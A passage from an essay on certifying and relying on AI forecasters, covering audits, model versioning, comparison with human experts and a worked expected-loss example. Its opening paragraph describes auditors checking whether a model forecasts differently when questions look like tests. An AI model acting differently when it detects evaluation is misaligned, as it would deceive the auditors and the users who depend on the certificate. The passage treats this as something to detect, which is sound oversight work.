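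An auditor with query access can look for such differences without waiting for outcomes. The auditor could take questions from ordinary use, resubmit them in the style of a test, and compare the two sets of forecasts. A consistent difference would be a reason to withhold the certificate. If there is none, the model may behave the same way in both settings, or the imitation of a test may have been unconvincing.

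A developer may test one version of a model and release another. The FDA's draft guidance asks developers to list any differences between the two and assess how they could affect safety. This is harder for a forecaster that relies on a search engine and another company's language model, because either could change without the developer knowing.

### The case for relying on AI forecasts anyway

People who reject AI forecasts because they lack a certificate still need probabilities from another source, and the alternatives have most of the same limits. Nobody can score a human expert's forecast of a pandemic in 2040 either. Harford recalls that in Tetlock's 2005 study of political and economic predictions, the specialists barely did better than chance. Alexander points out that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and that prediction markets cover only a small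 selection of questions.

AI forecasters are also easier to test than people. An auditor can ask the same version of an AI thousands of questions and repeat them with one fact changed, which no government could do with its own advisers. For frequent events whose outcomes are known quickly, such as hospital readmissions, a tested AI model therefore seems a better basis for decisions than an untested expert.

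Harford worries mainly about what people lose when they stop making forecasts themselves. Planning exercises bring experts and decision makers together to think through what could happen, and Tetlock and others have found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. A ministry could keep some of these benefits by having its staff write down their own forecasts before they see the AI's.

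Users can rely on an AI's forecast of a rare disaster without treating it as exact. Suppose protection costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 500, so it is worth buying if the chance of disaster is above 0.002. If the AI's forecast is 0.001, a user who treats it as exact would not buy the protection. But a user who thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI has missed something and the true figure is 0.01 would estimate the probability as 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0028. The expected loss is then 1.4, which is more than the protection costs, so this user should buy it.
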